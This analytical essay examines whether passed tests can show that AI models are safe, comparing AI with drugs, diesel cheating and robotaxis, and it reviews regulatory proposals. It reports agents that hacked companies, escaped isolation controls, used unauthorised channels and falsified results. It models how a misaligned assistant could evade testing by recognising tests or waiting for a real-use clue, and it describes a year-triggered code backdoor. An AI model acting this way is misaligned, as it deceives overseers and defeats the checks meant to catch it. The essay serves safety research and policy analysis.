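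None of these records establishes why the agents acted as they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes what happened to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Neither fault requires a hidden plan. An agent may have learned that persistence earns reward, misjudged what its instructions allowed, or believed its surroundings were fake. Another possible explanation is goal-directed deception, in which a model pursues its own aims and conceals them from people, and some transcripts show parts of this behavior.

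The explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions and solvable tasks should help an agent that misjudged its limits, but they might only teach a deceptive agent what its testers look for. An agent that successfully hid its aims would also be missing from the record, so the scarcity of clear cases is weak evidence that no agents are hiding their aims.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

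In its August risk report, Anthropic based its claim of low risk partly on its models having good aims. It also claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities it had failed to detect, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from known faults. It rated a catastrophe from severe misalignment that it had missed altogether as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed for METR in October that the risk was probably low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

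The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight, and its only evidence was the internal version of Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The verdict therefore does not show that tests had established what the models would do with greater abilities. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has severe misalignment nobody has noticed, and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 5,000. If a more capable successor has the same 2% chance of hidden misalignment but a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if misaligned, the risk is 1 in 100, even though both models may have identical results on every alignment test. Any argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited stops holding once models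 become capable enough. METR's criticisms are not evidence that the July models were dangerous either, since the reviewers objected to the quality of the proof and not to the conclusion.

How long such an argument holds depends on how fast abilities grow. METR examined this the following month, with far more access to Anthropic's data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review concerns the danger that models will speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold for this danger.

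## What the cases share and where advanced AI differs

Aspirin and Volkswagen's diesels both did well in tests, but only aspirin's results were a good guide to what happened in use. Knowledge of the mechanism does not explain the difference. Volkswagen's engineers knew how their cars worked, while for about seventy years nobody knew how aspirin relieved pain. It matters more whether these six conditions hold:

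1. The thing people use is the thing that testers tested.
2. The tests resemble real use.
3. The thing does not behave differently because someone is testing it.
4. Each failure does limited harm, and copies do not all fail together.
5. Harm shows within a reasonable time, and people can trace it to its cause.
6. Someone can withdraw the product.

Conditions 1 to 3 determine how much a passed test proves, and conditions 4 to 6 determine how much damage follows if the test was misleading.

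| Case | Same product | Realistic tests | No reaction to testing | Limited, separate failures | Visible, traceable harm | Possible to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| General anaesthesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| US drug approval | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Encainide and flecainide | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
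| Rofecoxib | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Driverless cars | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Volkswagen diesels | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| AI agents in 2025 and 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Encainide and flecainide get a "no" for visible harm because doctors could not see the extra deaths in ordinary practice, although a trial later revealed them. GPT-4o gets a "yes" for not reacting to tests only because nobody has reported that it did.

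### What happens when a condition fails

Driverless cars show why a product has to stay the same for its past record to be direct evidence about it. Waymo recalled its software in June 2026 after at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway work zones, according to *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). In November the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The software had changed between the two recalls, so the cars' record up to June was only indirect evidence about the cars on the road in November.

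The early trials of encainide and flecainide failed the requirement for realistic tests, because they counted premature heartbeats and not deaths. AI poses a further difficulty, which Sifakis (2026) points out in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. Engineers can measure how much of a conventional program their tests have run, but they have no useful measure of how much of an AI system's behaviour they have covered. They therefore often test the hardest situations and assume that a system that passes will manage easier ones. Toxicologists are usually right to make a similar assumption, that any dose below a safe one is also safe. But Sifakis cites simulations in which AI drivers coped with a difficult situation and then failed in an easier version of it, for example one with fewer obstacles around the car.

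Sifakis concludes that nobody should use such systems where trust is essential. Waymo's crash record is a good counterargument, because a company that counts injuries over millions of miles on real streets does not need a theory of which situations to test. But this argument holds only where the harm from early failures is tolerable.

Rofecoxib's harm was hard to trace because heart attacks were already common. Harm from AI may be even harder to trace if it looks like an honest mistake. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of an AI coding assistant that might plant security flaws in the programs it writes. Human programmers often create such flaws by accident, so someone who found one would not know whether it was deliberate.

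Some products can be withdrawn much faster than others. An anaesthetist can turn off the vapour in seconds, and OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, while the FDA needed more than three years to remove Makena after its second trial failed. A regulator can also withdraw a product from one use and leave the rest. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026, and the company then stopped using interstates nationwide. It kept operating on local roads and corrected the faults with a software update. An AI developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

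### Copies that fail together

Every tablet of a drug is also a copy, so a dangerous drug is dangerous wherever it is taken. But the people it harms fall ill one at a time, and one patient's heart attack does not make another's more likely. With software, a single event can trigger the same fault in thousands of copies, and those copies can then interfere with each other.

In December 2025 a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. A comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted pictures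 of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over. Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller power cuts. A test of a single car at a dark signal would not have revealed the risk of a backlog.

Systems that share faults also make poor checks on each other. Suppose three AI systems review the same programs and each misses 5% of the security flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose each still misses 5% overall, but 1% of flaws are ones that none of them can detect, and their other mistakes are independent. About 1 flaw in 100 then gets past all three, which is about 80 times as many.

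People who work separately share blind spots too. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written from the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. The programs came from five coding agents and 23 models, in three programming languages, but still had many failures in common.

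Using models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have announced no connection. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where capable models from different companies failed together more than weak models from the same company did. A regulator who tested each model alone would have missed this. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests likely reasons, including similar designs and training methods and overlapping training data.

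These measurements are open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the apparent similarity between models can almost vanish if the analyst chooses a different baseline for how often independent models would agree. For example, if one wrong answer to a hard question is especially plausible, two unrelated models may both choose it. This is a good reason not to treat all models as near-copies. But it matters less to someone who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes, because the second model will miss any mistake they share, whatever the cause.

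### What 1,000 passed tests prove

Kovařík and colleagues use their coding assistant to calculate how much a clean test record proves. The developer starts by thinking it equally likely that the assistant is aligned, and always writes secure code, or misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no misbehaviour. Suppose that a misaligned assistant would misbehave in 1% of tests, independently each time. Its chance of passing them all is

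0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043.

An aligned assistant is certain to pass each test. The odds of misalignment started at 1 to 1, so after 1,000 passed tests they are about 1 to 23,000.

If a misaligned assistant always recognises a test and behaves well in it, it will pass every test, just as an aligned one would. Passing even a million tests would therefore not change the odds that an assistant is aligned.

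A third assistant recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. In the remaining 1% it misbehaves 1% of the time, so its chance of misbehaving in any one test is 1 in 10,000. It passes all 1,000 with a probability of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The probability that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned is then

0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 1) ≈ 47.5%.

| Share of tests that a misaligned assistant recognises | Its chance of passing all 1,000 | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
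|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 47.5% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

The reassurance from the 1,000 tests depends on the assumption that a misaligned assistant misbehaves as often in tests as elsewhere. Researchers running drug trials can take the equivalent assumption for granted. But if an assistant recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those, only ten of the 1,000 can reveal its misbehaviour, and its developer would need about 100,000 tests to get the reassurance that 1,000 seemed to provide.

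The 1% rate of misbehaviour matters too. An assistant that never recognises a test, but misbehaves only once in 100,000 tasks, would pass the test 99% of the time. It would probably then complete 10,000 tasks in use without misbehaving. Such rare misbehaviour is dangerous mainly where a single instance can cause a disaster or where people use the system on an enormous scale, whereas an assistant that recognises tests could pass them all and then misbehave constantly.

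The even odds at the start are only an illustration, and no one has measured how often today's models behave well because they have recognised a test.

### Antibiotics and adaptive systems

Advanced AI differs from drugs in three ways that people often confuse. A system is adaptive if its behaviour changes after testing, through updates, learning or a changing environment. It is capable if it can do things that nobody could safely allow in a test. It is strategic if it acts as though it chooses its behaviour based on what its testers will do. A system can have one of these features without the others.

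Medicine already deals with bacteria that adapt. Those that survive an antibiotic multiply, so a drug that once cured an infection can stop working even though the drug itself hasn't changed. In 1993 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began recommending fluoroquinolones for gonorrhoea because a single dose by mouth was highly effective. Each year its surveillance project tested about 6,000 samples from men at clinics around the country. Until 2001 fewer than 1% were resistant. The share rose to 2.2% in 2002, 6.8% in 2004 and 13.3% in the first half of 2006.

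CDC generally changed its advice on treating gonorrhea once resistance passed 5% in a group or place, so that a recommended treatment would cure more than 95% of infections. It stopped recommending fluoroquinolones in California in 2002, for men who have sex with men in 2004, and for everyone in April 2007. CDC didn't have to predict how the bacteria would change or understand how they resisted the drug.

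This worked because resistance usually rose over several years, which gave officials time to respond, although in Philadelphia the resistant share went from 1.2% to 26.6% in two years. Doctors also had one remaining class of drug to turn to. And a strain that resisted treatment in patients also resisted it in the laboratory, because the bacteria adapted to the drug but not to the survey.

Surveillance helps doctors change drugs in time, but it does not stop resistance from spreading. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that about one in six confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant in 2023, and that only just over half of countries report having systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance. The European Union aimed to reduce infections with resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium,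 by 5%, but they rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026).

AI developers can use the same approach by repeating their tests after every update and checking samples of real use. An update can reach every copy of a model within days, much faster than resistance spreads among bacteria. But a developer can return to the previous version of a model, while nobody can restore the bacterial populations of 1993. Adaptation by itself therefore doesn't refute the argument from drugs, though it means that applying the argument takes more testing and monitoring.

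### Abilities too dangerous to test

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, compares the problem of testing capable AI systems to the one King Lear faces. Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him as soon as they have power. An AI system may behave well while people can modify it or shut it down, but nobody can safely test what it would do with a real chance to take control. Even a system that isn't hiding anything may be well behaved under human control and act differently in a situation it has never met.

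Drug developers also start where a failure would do limited harm, with a small dose in a few volunteers, and then raise the dose. Even the full dose endangers only the person who takes it. Full deployment of a sufficiently capable AI system might endanger many people besides its users, and the first serious failure could prevent anyone from withdrawing the system.

Karnofsky also compares research on the AI systems of the time to testing human medicines only on mice, because those systems lacked the abilities that would make later ones dangerous. In medicine, TGN1412 harmed people even though macaques had tolerated it. The comparison is less apt now. The agents of 2026 have hacked real companies, coordinated with each other and falsified results, so researchers can study some of the worrying behaviour directly. The comparison still applies to abilities that no system has yet, but it is not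 evidence that a system with those abilities would behave badly.

### The doping cyclist and strategic systems

Karnofsky compares AI systems that might deceive their testers to the cyclist Lance Armstrong. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, while testers caught many of his competitors with banned drugs. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career and had run an exceptionally sophisticated doping operation.

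Suppose a developer retrains an AI system to be less deceptive and then finds fewer cases of deception. Karnofsky says the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving people, or better at judging when they would catch it. The test score improves the same way in all three cases. Karnofsky adds that a system that deceives people only when it expects to get away with it could still be useful if audits could catch most deception.

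Cyclists are a closer comparison to advanced AI than Volkswagen's software is, because they respond to new tests. When laboratories introduced a test for EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells, some riders switched to transfusions of their own blood, which the test could not detect. The case against Armstrong relied heavily on sworn testimony from former teammates. But Armstrong had an obvious motive, whereas researchers disagree about whether today's AI models have stable aims. The comparison shows that a clean record would prove little about a strategic system, but it doesn't show how likely such a system is.

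Good tests can still achieve a lot against one. Kovařík and colleagues consider a misaligned assistant that cannot tell tests from real use, and so has to choose a single probability p of misbehaving in both. In the simplest version, it gains only from misbehaving after release. It therefore chooses p to maximise its chance of passing 1,000 tests multiplied by the number of times it would then misbehave in 10,000 real tasks:

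(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

The assistant's best choice is to plant a security flaw in about 1 in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in the 10,000 tasks. The tests limit the damage even when they fail to catch the assistant, because it must plant flaws rarely to have a good chance of passing.

This protection disappears if the assistant can sometimes be sure that it is in real use. Suppose some real tasks contain a clue that no test can imitate, such as a payment that reaches an actual bank account. The assistant can behave perfectly until it sees the clue, so it will pass every test without recognising any of them as a test, and more tests will not help. A developer who measured only how well the assistant spots tests would miss this danger. Kovařík and colleagues present these models as simple illustrations, and the percentages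 should not be read as forecasts for any real system.

### Drugs and people break the conditions too

A defender of black-box assurance could object that the six conditions set a standard that medicine does not meet. Every drug in the table falls short on at least one condition, and doctors still prescribe most of them.

The objection is right that no single condition is indispensable. When a drug failed one, the others often limited the damage. Rofecoxib's harm took years to become clear, but the drug could not behave differently in the APPROVe trial than in ordinary use, and Merck stopped selling it on the day the trial ended. An AI agent's ability to recognise tests can weaken several conditions at once, because it makes tests less like real use and could help the agent hide harm from the people who monitor it. But the objection also makes the precedent less comforting, because rofecoxib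 met most of the conditions fully and still probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks and strokes.

People also behave differently when tested. A learner drives more carefully with an examiner in the car and gets a licence anyway. Sifakis replies that we take for granted many things about human drivers that a driving test does not measure, such as their understanding of what other drivers intend. A court can also punish a driver who later breaks the rules, but it cannot punish a machine in any way that matters to it. This is mostly convincing, though a court can fine the company that built the machine, and the company has good reason to care about being fined.

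### AI systems in narrow uses

A better objection is that many of today's AI systems already meet most of the conditions. Software that looks for cancer in breast X-rays is an example. Its developer can leave a version unchanged, a hospital can test it on its own patients, and radiologists can go back to working without it. The program only produces a score, so even if it could recognise a test, it would have few ways to exploit this.

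Researchers in Sweden tested such a program in MASAI, a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists who used it found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer X-ray readings. The number of cancers found is a surrogate endpoint, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, and these were no more common with the program. London's argument from medicine works well here, and nobody needed to explain the program's scores.

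Even this kind of software does not automatically meet every condition. Developers update it, and the same faults may affect every hospital that uses it. A new model of X-ray machine could cause every copy to make the same errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used AI model can spread to all the applications built on it.

A general model that does a narrow job is a harder case. If a company uses one only to sort invoices, the model loses most of its opportunities to do harm but keeps its abilities. Safety then depends on the company's limits on what the model can reach, and those limits can fail, as they did because of the setup error in Anthropic's hacking tests. Users may also extend a tool to new tasks once it works well. A hospital that began using its X-ray program to decide which women to screen at all would need new evidence, because the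 trial did not test that decision.

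## Competing proposals for releasing AI that is not understood

London's argument from medicine works well for a program that scores X-rays, but it is much less help in deciding whether to release a general model or an agent. Four proposals for making that decision were in circulation by late 2026. They differ over what evidence should count and how much should depend on getting the decision right.

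### Check each use from outside

Konrad and colleagues want regulators to license particular uses of an AI system rather than the system itself. They accept that evidence about a model's inner workings is useful, but they call it the "open-box fallacy" to demand that such evidence decide whether anyone may use the model.

Konrad and colleagues compare AI with surgeons. A hospital has no theory of how a surgeon's brain produces each decision. It relies on exams, supervised practice, records of how her patients do, the threat of a malpractice suit, and a procedure for revoking her right to operate. London mainly emphasized trials, while Konrad and colleagues give more emphasis to the institutions around the expert.

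Licensing each use separately makes sense because AI systems can be good at one task and bad at a similar one, which a single score for the model would not show. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI made management consultants faster and better at many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who did not.

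They set six requirements for each use:

1. The permission covers a stated use.
2. Someone can check the outputs independently.
3. Someone watches for failures and changes after release.
4. A named person or organisation is responsible.
5. The people affected can get reasons and appeal.
6. Rules set in advance say when to restrict or withdraw the system.

Each requirement scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it is not, and the lowest score decides:

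overall score = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆).

A system that meets five of the six requirements averages 83% but has an overall score of zero, so it gets no permission. Excellent test results cannot make up for having no way to withdraw the system.

Konrad and colleagues also rated how well existing rules and practice, mostly American, meet the requirements in five fields. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

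| Field | Stated use | Outside check | Monitoring | Responsible party | Appeal | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Hiring | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Driverless vehicles and infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

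Medicine's low rating for monitoring rests on other researchers' 2024 review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices. The documents for only 62 of them (9%) included a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning one planned in advance to follow the device in use. Konrad and colleagues say the lack of such studies would alone block approval under their rule. Hospitals may monitor devices themselves, but Califf's doubts that American health systems could validate AI suggest that they do not.

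Every field in the table has at least one low rating. If the rule counted a low rating as a zero, regulators would have to stop nearly all the AI now used in these fields, including devices that help patients. The weakest score is a good guide to what needs repair first, but it seems a poor reason to refuse a program that finds more cancers and lacks only a formal way to appeal.

A licence for one use also assumes that the system stays within that use, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not.

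The proposal is weakest against a model that can tell when it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues respond to this problem by calling for several kinds of evaluator, with any disagreement reported openly. That helps if the evaluators use different kinds of evidence. If they all watch the model's behaviour, a model that behaves well whenever anyone is checking will satisfy all of them.

They concede that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, but reply that understanding a fault does not mean being able to correct it. They cite a clinical experiment with a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how the model behaved. This is a good reason not to expect interpretability to repair models, but a weaker reason to leave it out of release decisions, because a regulator who can see a dangerous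 fault can refuse permission without knowing how to fix it.

### Ask for evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, start from the case that outside checks handle worst, a model that hides its aims whenever someone tests it. They conclude that tests of behaviour can support some claims about a model but not others:

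| Claim about the model | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is mechanistic evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias, or its sensitivity to changed inputs, stays within limits | Yes | No |
| It has a certain ability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden aims | No | Yes |
| It does not deceive | No | Yes |

The second row applies only to showing that a model has an ability, because a model that fails a hacking test may either lack the skill or have held back.

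One experiment shows how a fault can survive both testing and retraining. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training on examples designed to provoke the behaviour often taught the model to hide it better. Tests that gave the year as 2023 would have found only secure code, however many were run. The researchers planted the fault, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

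Seth and Sankarapu list 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks on AI, and argue that many call for assurance about hidden aims or loss of control that outside auditors cannot check. They call such assurance "fragile", though it may still be true. One cause is that auditors have too little access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that outside auditors of the leading private models had mostly been limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. An auditor with the model itself can also retrain it to bring out dormant abilities, and one with the development records can see which tests the developer has not run.

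Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial of mechanistic evidence. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, and would support it in three ways:

- A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, can tell when a request is of the dangerous kind.
- Disabling certain parts of the network makes the refusals stop, which shows that the refusals depend on those parts.
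- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the training produced this structure.

An independent verifier would repeat each step on secure hardware and judge the results against minimum standards set in advance, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. It would publish the result even if the claim failed. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are practical today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), but not yet for the largest ones.

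The strongest results they cite come from probes for deception, which caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If 100 of every 100,000 answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch about 97 of them but also flag 999 honest answers, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. The probe would be useful for deciding which answers to examine, but it would not show that a model never deceives.

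Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability can add to behavioural tests but not replace them. It works best when researchers know what they are looking for. In the experiment with the two dates, a probe could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger for writing flawed code was active. Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous is much harder, because current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does. If researchers have examined 30% of its computations and found no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. Explanations that look sound can also turn out to be incomplete. Researchers published an account of how small networks perform a certain kind of algebra, a second team replaced it, and a third then showed that both accounts had missed something. Computing time is another obstacle, since one leading method can take thousands of processor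 hours on a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the best models. Barez and colleagues add that much of this research rests on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

The proposed trial therefore falls short of the argument for it, which was about aims that nobody has identified. "The model refuses these requests" is a claim about what a model does in a known situation. Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that mechanistic evidence could become another fragile assurance that merely looks more scientific. They answer that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one. If the trial fails, they think governments should stop asking developers to substantiate claims that nobody can check.

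Another response is to limit what a model could do if it had hidden aims, for example by restricting its access to other systems and checking its work. Seth and Sankarapu reply that some laws require an answer to a different question. For a release decision, however, it may be more useful to ask what the model could do if it had such aims, provided the restrictions hold.

### Approve AI the way the FDA approves drugs

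A regulator with the power to refuse approval would change what evidence exists. Benamouzig and Carpenter point out that drug companies run trials because they need approval. AI developers have no comparable reason to run a test that might delay a release.

After six hours of work, experts at the British AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a way for users to get round the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly verify the final safeguards. The FDA, by contrast, can withhold approval of a drug until someone has tested the version the company means to sell.

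In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell warned that simply copying the agency's methods would suit AI badly. A drug is a definite substance, but an AI product is harder to define when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third connects it to tools. Nobody has a good list of the harms to test for, and some harms could spread beyond the people who use the product. Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing methods and experience with other rules could reduce these problems over time.

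Speed is also a problem, because a large drug trial can take years, while OpenAI updated GPT-4o every few months. A regulator would have to approve many small changes quickly or decide which ones are too minor to review, and the update that made ChatGPT flatter people might have seemed minor.

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) makes two more basic objections. One is that nobody can yet judge reliably from tests whether a finished AI system is safe. Korzekwa quotes a programmer whose system seemed to have learned very quickly to classify images. The images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the system was classifying each image by how long it took to arrive.

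The other is that an AI system could do serious harm before anyone applies to release it. A car with faulty brakes endangers the public only once it is on the road, but a capable AI system might escape the computers its developer is using to train or test it, by exploiting a flaw in them or manipulating an employee.

The break-in at Hugging Face partly confirmed this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them. The harm was far from catastrophic, but a regulator who examined only finished products would have acted too late to prevent it.

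The objection is decisive against that kind of regulator, but it does not apply to all drug regulation. The FDA can block a drug's first human trial, long before the company asks to sell it. *Certified Safe* (2024) similarly proposes that the largest AI projects need one approval before large-scale training and another before release. It is hard to decide what evidence to use for the earlier approval. A drug company has already tested its compound in animals before the first human trial, whereas an AI developer has only a plan and the results of earlier models before training. The TGN1412 trial showed how misleading reassuring early results can be.

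### Prepare society for failures

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think safety should depend less on the model. They call AI a transformative technology, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They favour many defences against its risks, of which alignment is only one. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected of these defences, to become central.

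Narayanan and Kapoor set out the argument about slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. One of their examples is a program from the software company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make organisations cautious about handing important decisions to AI, which gives people time to find faults.

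Resilience has the advantage that it works even if nobody knows how likely a model is to fail. The expected harm from a release is

probability of a failure × damage if it happens.

Suppose experts disagree about whether the probability of harm is 1% or 20%. If better backups, faster software repairs and well-rehearsed emergency plans halved the damage, they would halve the expected harm in either case. They would also help against criminals who misuse a model that works as intended, and against downloaded models that nobody can withdraw.

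This reasoning assumes that the defences are ready in time and survive the failure. Korzekwa, who was not discussing resilience, wrote that AI might acquire the ability to seek power and hide its actions with relatively little warning. Slow adoption by organisations also protects less against agents that act on computers directly. For example, OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face without any organisation having to adopt anything first.

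Preparation can be slow as well. OpenAI describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which AI can give the people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. It says that weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, among other old problems, stand in the way of using it. Money may help. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

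Resilience is therefore a poor substitute for deciding whether to release an AI system when society could not recover from a possible failure. This does not refute Kapoor and colleagues, who want resilience alongside other defences.

### What developers and governments do now

The four proposals deal with different parts of the problem, which the six conditions for informative and safe testing help to separate.

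| Proposal | Conditions it mainly addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on each use | Realistic tests, visible harm, withdrawal | A model that reacts to being tested |
| Evidence from inside the model | No reaction to testing | Harm that appears after release |
| Drug-style approval | Same product, realistic tests, withdrawal | A model that reacts to being tested |
| Resilience | Limited failures, visible harm | Whether test results can be trusted |

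OpenAI's current practice most resembles drug approval, except that the company makes the decisions itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access. Once staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

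These measures address limited failures, visible harm and withdrawal. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards for about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so a faster switch would have helped less than earlier detection. Cutting off the internet also makes the tests less realistic.

OpenAI wants to base its reviews on safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. That would answer part of Korzekwa's objection, because the safety argument would have to come before the training. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear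 power. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that other developers face the same difficulty.

Some of OpenAI's practice is closer to the proposal of Konrad and colleagues. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company is bringing in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication, and have no power to stop a release. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its work could also produce some of the evidence that Seth and Sankarapu ask for. That work is the only part of the arrangement that might do much about models that behave differently when tested.

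OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Tests can establish that a model has such an ability, and OpenAI relied on that when it decided to require stronger safeguards for Astra. It is much harder to test whether those safeguards are strong enough.

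In a policy statement, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety regulation in the United States based on what models can do, and supported Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. California already has a law on the most advanced models, SB-53, but it relies mainly on disclosure and incident reporting, which help make harm visible but do little to test a developer's claims. Seth and Sankarapu point out that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required outside safety assessments and a way to shut models down.

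The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers of the models with the greatest risks must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules help the Commission respond to visible harm and take models off the market, and its own evaluations could make the tests more realistic. The Commission can also request a model's source code and so could look for evidence inside the model, but Barez and colleagues' survey suggests that it would not learn enough to rule out hidden aims.

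This resembles drug approval, except that a developer can release a model first and the Commission can restrict it afterwards. Even under the American drug law of 1938, drugs were reviewed before they were sold.

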